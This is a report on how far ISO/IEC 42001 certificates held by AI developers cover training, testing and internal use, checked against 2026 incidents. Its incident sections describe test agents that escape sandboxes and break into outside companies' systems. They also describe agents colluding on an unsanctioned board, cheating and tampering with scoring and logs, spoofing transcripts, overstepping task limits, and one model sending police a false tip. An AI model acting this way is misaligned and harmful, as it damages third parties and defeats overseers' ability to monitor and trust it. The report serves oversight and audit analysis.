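- The public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 dated 21 October 2025, but it gives a general description of the standard where a reader might hope for the scope.

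If the certificate has the usual three-year term, it will expire around January 2028. Schellman issued it about six months before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, so the rule on including all significant processes and risks did not yet apply in its final form. The scope may have changed since then, so readers may want to ask for the current version of the certificate.

### Certificates for services and for a model family

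AWS's scope is the most product-based. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other companies; Amazon Q Business, an assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. AWS announced the certification in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* says the certification validates how the company manages risks from "AI development, deployment, and operation", and refers readers to the certificate for the list of services.

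In the certificate, "development" could include training for Amazon's own models on Bedrock, but almost certainly not for the models that other companies supply, because AWS does not train those.

Two of Microsoft's certificates have this difficulty. One covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, which refers to their "continuous development, deployment, and operation". According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, Copilot's default model is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained, and customers can choose Anthropic's Claude models instead. "Development" here most naturally means that Microsoft builds and changes the assistant around those models. Microsoft reviews suppliers' security and privacy before it integrates their models, but this review is not an audit of their training runs.

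The other certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue that Microsoft says includes Azure OpenAI models. Microsoft holds the certificate, so the audit concerned Microsoft's management system. It is not evidence of how OpenAI trains or tests the same models.

The reported scope of the 365 certificate has changed over time. When Microsoft announced it in March 2025, it covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and what was then called Business Chat. By May 2026, Help Net Security reported that Microsoft had added Copilot Studio, for a total of three AI systems, but Microsoft's overview lists only two services. Help Net Security also reported that Copilot had been "recertified" for the second consecutive year. An audit after one year would normally be a surveillance audit. The dates on the certificate should show whether Mastermind issued a new one early or "recertified"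 was used loosely.

Google's certificate names much larger units, which Google lists as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Google also says the certificate is in the CertSearch database. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, writes of improvement "across our AI lifecycle". Manfra is an executive at Google Cloud, while Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, so it is unclear whether "our" includes DeepMind. If the certified organisation is Google Cloud alone, DeepMind may be a supplier to it, even though both belong to the same company. The certificate holder's name and the list of sites would help settle this.

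IBM's certificate is the most relevant to pre-release work because it names a family of models. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* explains that the certification applies to the AIMS of the Granite language models. The article also describes how IBM tracks the sources and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. Training is very likely in scope, because it would be difficult to audit the management of a model family without looking at how the company makes the models.

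Gauthier and Leist describe stress tests against real-world threats as going "beyond certification requirements", so the auditors may not have examined them. IBM also publishes its Granite models openly, so its certification is a poor test of whether auditors could get access to secret training methods at a frontier developer. But Schellman certified both IBM's model family and AWS's four services, which shows that one certification body can accept very different kinds of scope.

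Cohere's *Trust Center* lists ISO 42001 with only the words "Artificial Intelligence Management System", without stating a scope. As of September 2026, Mistral's help-page answer about its certifications listed SOC 2, an American type of audit report on a company's controls, and the ISO standards for information security and privacy, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

### OpenAI's status

In June 2026, OpenAI wrote on its security page that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models", and named two roles for itself, producer and provider. On the same page, OpenAI used the word "certifications" for information security and privacy. The difference in wording may be deliberate, since a company can follow the standard without a certificate, or it may be careless drafting.

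Two later OpenAI pages do not list ISO/IEC 42001. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has no column for it in a table of products and the frameworks that cover them. On 16 November 2026, the *Trust Portal* listed certification to ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701, which concern information security, cloud services and privacy. The portal also offered an "ISO SoA". It listed no other ISO certifications, so this document probably belongs to the security standard and is not evidence of an AI certificate.

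Websites that track vendors' certifications do not help much. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026) recorded ISO/IEC 42001 as verified on the trust portal on 10 June, while EFROS (2026) reported that OpenAI had no such attestation as of May. Both could be right if OpenAI's status changed between those dates. But EFROS also reported that Anthropic had none as of May, sixteen months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so EFROS's report about OpenAI deserves little weight.

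As of November 2026, OpenAI has described an AIMS, but there is not enough evidence to say that it is certified. A certificate number would quickly settle the question.

If there is a certificate and it follows the June wording, its scope could be fairly wide. OpenAI is the only company discussed here that publicly names its roles, and one of them, "producer", suggests that training and testing are in scope. The wording also lists "models" separately from "products", which gives some support for including a model that is not yet in any product. However, "consumer and business" may qualify both words, and OpenAI does not call itself a user, so the description gives little support for including its staff's use of unreleased models.

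### How many descriptions name work before release

| Holder | What the holder describes as covered | Training | Capability research | Testing | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AIMS; listed among credentials for commercial products | "Developed" only | Not named | Named, without saying at what stage | Not named |
| AWS | Four services | "Development" only | Not named | Not named | Not named |
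| Google | Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | "Developing" only | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| IBM | Granite language models | Training data described, but not the run | Not named | Described, partly as beyond the requirements | Not named |
| Microsoft (365) | Copilot, Copilot Chat and, by May 2026, Copilot Studio | "Development" only | Not named | Risk evaluation before release | AI agents that help with reviews |
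| Microsoft (Azure) | Foundry Models, Security Copilot | "Developed" only | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Cohere | No scope given | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI (certificate unconfirmed) | Consumer and business products and models | Implied by "producer" | Not named | Implied by "producer" | Not named |

Leaving out OpenAI, the table has seven certificates, and six of their descriptions use some form of the word "develop". Only IBM's description, which mentions training data, and the Microsoft 365 one, which mentions risk evaluation, are more specific about work before release. No description mentions a training run, capability research or internal use of unreleased models. Microsoft uses review agents internally, but Help Net Security describes them as helping with governance, not as systems that the certificate covers.

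The table does not include xAI, Meta or any Chinese developer, and their absence is no evidence that they lack a certificate.

"Not named" also means something different in an announcement than on a certificate. An announcement is meant to reassure customers, and its writer may leave out research simply because customers didn't ask about it. An omission matters more on a certificate, which covers only what its scope statement includes. That statement can include or exclude capability research without mentioning it. "All AI activities" includes it, and "operation of the assistant" excludes it. Words such as "development" are less clear, and a reader should treat training as unconfirmed until the certificate holder explains what the word includes.

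### What the wording cannot show

"Development" means different work at different companies. At IBM it includes making the Granite models, while for Microsoft 365 Copilot it probably means building software around other companies' models. Even when a company trains its own models, the word may cover the large training run but not the hundreds of experiments before it.

The scope statement also does not show which controls apply to training. The Statement of Applicability does, but companies do not usually publish it. Microsoft gives customers access to an audit report as well as the certificate. This is better than a certificate alone because a report can show what the auditors examined, although it may not cover any one training run in detail.

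Some certificate holders advertise clean audit results. IBM reported no nonconformities in a process that took less than three months, AWS reported no findings, and Microsoft's 365 certificate had two consecutive audits without any. These results are favourable evidence about the sample that the auditors examined, but a narrow scope makes a clean result easier to get. EY CertifyPoint is unusually frank about the limits of sampling, stating that its certificate for Google is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation.

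### Questions for the holder

A buyer or regulator can resolve most of these doubts with specific questions. "Does your certificate cover the AI life cycle?" is a bad one, because almost any holder can say yes. These are harder to answer vaguely:

1. What is the exact scope statement, and may we see every page of the current certificate and of the first one?
2. Which company or unit is the certified organisation, and does it employ the people who train your models?
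3. Did the certification body count you as a producer, a provider, a user or a combination of these when it calculated the audit time? How many people did it count?
4. Does "development" in your scope include pretraining and reinforcement learning? Which document says so?
5. When did auditors last examine the records of a large training run, and which run was it?
6. Are research models that you never intend to release in scope? If only some are, what decides which ones?
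7. Which unreleased models do your staff use today, and does the scope include that use?
8. Which Annex A controls does your SoA exclude, and for what reasons?
9. What controls have you added for launching a training run, protecting checkpoints and isolating test environments?
10. Which parts of the scope did the last surveillance audit leave out?
11. Has your certification body audited you under ISO/IEC 42006, and did it ask you to change the scope?

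A certificate holder may have good commercial reasons to withhold the statement of applicability (SoA) or the name of an unreleased model. It can still answer the fourth, sixth and seventh questions, because a competitor learns very little from a yes or no about scope. A buyer who receives only a link to the announcement should assume that the certificate covers the named product and none of the earlier work. A regulator with the power to demand documents should start with the audit report and compare the work it describes with the developer's own list of training runs and internal systems.

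## Testing a scope against the 2026 incidents in evaluation and internal use

In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Claude models also took actions on real websites that nobody at Anthropic had intended. Anyone who has to draw or judge a scope can use these incidents to test it, by asking three questions about each one:

1. Would the activity fall inside a scope that names only customer services?
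2. Which control would have applied under a wider scope?
3. Would a yearly audit based on samples have noticed the weakness beforehand?

The third question concerns the weakness that led to the incident. Before a break-in happens, an auditor might find that nobody has checked whether a test environment can reach the internet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

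METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned between 7 and 13 July, although each worked in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. METR's figures, cited in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, include more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

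A services scope would not have covered any of this, because the agents were taking a test and had no customers. Under a wider scope, the controls on testing (A.6.2.4) and event logs (A.6.2.8) would have been relevant. OpenAI would also have needed to add its own isolation control, since Annex A does not require isolation.

A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the software flaw, which nobody knew about. But according to thezvi, something like the message board had been available to the models during months of training. An auditor who asked for evidence that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate might have learned that nobody had tested this.

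The right fix also depends on why the agents broke in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did so to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. A developer that accepted the first explanation might secure its answer keys but leave the agents with the same reason to attack.

### Four break-ins through one partner's test environments

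OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents within a day (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August, it found a fourth that the first search had missed. According to its September assessment, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

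The consequences differed:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Through one of them it got into a security company's database.
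- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that the system was real.

All four happened in environments built by the same partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. Neither company knew until July, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of that month had not noticed the intrusions either.

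Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs as the tests ran, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

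The services scope excludes these tests too. Under a wider scope, two Annex A controls apply. A.10.2 requires the organisation to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners and suppliers, and A.10.3 requires a process for ensuring that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. A written line such as "Irregular closes internet access and Anthropic verifies it before each test" would have addressed the misunderstanding.

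How much wider the scope has to be depends on the model. A life-cycle scope like Wexcombe's, which covers testing of a named model family, would include the tests of Opus and Mythos. It might exclude the internal research model, although Anthropic rates that model as about as capable as Mythos 5. Only a scope like the company-wide one clearly covers all four.

Even that scope would not cover every decision when an outsider runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's AI management system (AIMS) could cover the decision to supply a model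 without its usual cyber safeguards and the conditions attached to it, but not the institute's decision to connect the model to the internet.

### Real websites and a false police tip

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) caused less harm. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

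In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page contained a police form. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip, dated 18 July, as spam and that nobody passed it on for investigation. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

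Anthropic had already given the model a list of prohibited actions: logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. The list did not include filling in forms. Under a wider scope, A.9.4, on using systems as intended, would have given Anthropic a reason to write such a list, though not necessarily a complete one. The delay relates more closely to A.6.2.6, on monitoring.

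An auditor could have noticed the gap in the list only by choosing this test from among many and thinking of forms that should not receive invented answers. The slow detection would have been easier to find, because the auditor could ask someone to trigger a harmless prohibited action and measure how long anyone takes to respond.

Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so this incident involved a released model. Of the four models involved in the break-ins, Anthropic counts Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as production models, and the other two were an early checkpoint and an internal research model. A services scope covers the company's support for a customer using Haiku 4.5 through the API, but not the developer's own test that sends the same model to random websites.

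A scope of "testing and internal use of AI models, whether or not released" would include the false tip, but one limited to unreleased models would exclude it.

### The three questions side by side

| Incident | Inside a services scope? | Most relevant controls under a wider scope | Would a yearly audit have noticed the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No | Testing, event logs, and an added control on isolation | Not the unknown flaw; possibly the lack of a test for communication between agents |
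| Four break-ins from Irregular's environments | No | Responsibilities and suppliers, and an added check on internet access | Possibly, if auditors had examined this supplier and asked for proof of isolation |
| UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 | No | Responsibilities shared with outside testers | Only the lack of conditions on how the tester used the model |
| False police tip | No | Intended use and monitoring | Probably not the missing rule on forms; possibly the slow detection |

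The "no" answers in the second column assume that the certification body accepted the narrow scope. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the body could have argued that safety tests of a model on sale are a significant process for the service. That argument would have been hard to extend to the internal research model.

### What a yearly visit could have found

Reading randomly chosen transcripts would have been nearly useless. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, so an auditor who picked 20 at random would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them.

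The open internet connection was much easier to find, because all the incidents came through one partner. An auditor could have picked Irregular from the supplier list, asked who was responsible for isolation, and requested the latest test result. If nobody could produce one, that would have been a useful finding even if no model had yet used the connection.

Records can also be false. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed. If 7% of all transcripts were spoofed, a random sample of 20 would have about a 77% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise it, for example by comparing the transcript with network logs that the agents could not alter.

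An audit can lag far behind the work, as the dates of Anthropic's certificate show. Anthropic announced the certificate in January 2025 and began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so the initial audit could not have examined those evaluations in operation, even if the scope statement covered them. On the usual yearly cycle, a surveillance visit would have been due by about January 2026, the month of the earliest known break-in, and the next one a year later. The other three break-ins, the UK test and the false tip all became known between those two dates.

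A longer and more technical examination can find things that a yearly audit would probably miss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including reinforcement learning runs that nobody was monitoring when the exercise began. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated this.

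Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks, or about 30 working days between them, on one monitoring system. That is more than the 25 auditor days estimated for the whole of Wexcombe's life-cycle scope. They also had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

### Why a wider scope might have mattered

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's account of what it did before the incidents. In early April, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and expanded its monitoring of internal agents. According to Anthropic, "What this work missed was evaluations", especially outside evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk tests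 as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic overlooked an activity despite spending heavily on security. A wider scope is meant to prevent this kind of omission. If "evaluations, including those run by partners" had been in the AIMS scope, Anthropic would have had to assess their risks, assign an owner, and include them in the internal audits that clause 9 requires. The company runs these audits itself and can hold them more often than the certification body visits.

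Anthropic believes that the four break-ins would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now asks outside testers to take three ordinary precautions, all of which an auditor can check: verifying isolation before every evaluation, stating in each prompt what is out of bounds, and monitoring runs in real time.

If monitoring had detected the January break-in, clause 10.2 would have given Anthropic reason to look for the same failure in the partner's other environments. That search might have prevented the incidents from April onwards.

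### Why it might have made no difference

Before July, almost everyone involved believed the test environments were offline. A risk assessment would probably have recorded "no internet access" as an existing safeguard and rated the remaining risk as low. Anthropic acknowledges that an evaluation with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Auditors applying a risk-based standard might therefore have focused on other areas.

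Auditors also probably would not have caught what specialists missed. Anthropic's pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment this severe. When the company later tried new monitors on the records, those that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. An auditor who checked only that a monitor was running could have recorded full conformity.

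Anthropic's reinforcement learning work shows that a documented review can also fail. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. It required every repaired environment to pass a new review, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These measures were already more demanding than anything in Annex A, so including them in a certified scope might have added little.

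The cause of an incident can also be hard to establish. In July, Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An auditor who accepted the July explanation could have approved a repair that closed the internet connection without addressing the models' behaviour.

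A wider scope would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the four break-ins, because they shared a simple weakness that a competent person could have checked for in an afternoon. It would probably have been much less effective against the unknown flaw in OpenAI's sandbox. In the case of the false police tip, it might have done more to shorten the delay than to prevent the tip from being sent. All of this depends on someone asking for proof of isolation instead of a document that describes it.

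### Why Anthropic and OpenAI cannot settle whether certification helps

Anthropic held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout 2026. OpenAI described an AIMS in June but did not list a certificate on its trust portal in November. A supporter of certification could point out that Anthropic's incidents involved single agents using an open connection, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic also had break-ins, and looked for them only after a competitor disclosed its own.

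Neither argument shows much about certification. Anthropic's public descriptions do not establish whether its certificate covers these evaluations. If it does not, the break-ins are not evidence of how well the standard works where it applies. OpenAI may also have followed much of the standard without a certificate, which would make the two companies more alike than their certification status suggests.

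The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches for them. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it went back to transcripts that its first search had missed. A developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to report and might look safer. The companies also used different models and tests, and probably ran different numbers of tests.

Even a real difference in safety between certified and uncertified companies could have a cause other than certification. A company that already takes security seriously may be more likely to seek a certificate. A less cautious company may also seek one, mainly because its business customers ask for it.

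The two cases show that holding a certificate did not guarantee that Anthropic's models would stay out of other organisations' systems, but they leave open whether certification makes such incidents rarer.

A fair comparison would need many developers with known scopes, the same definition of an incident, and an equally thorough search of each company's records. Researchers would then compare incidents per thousand test runs, preferably before and after certification. METR, which has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. If developers kept those logs in a common format and recorded whether each activity was inside a certified scope, researchers could begin to measure whether certification makes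 a difference.
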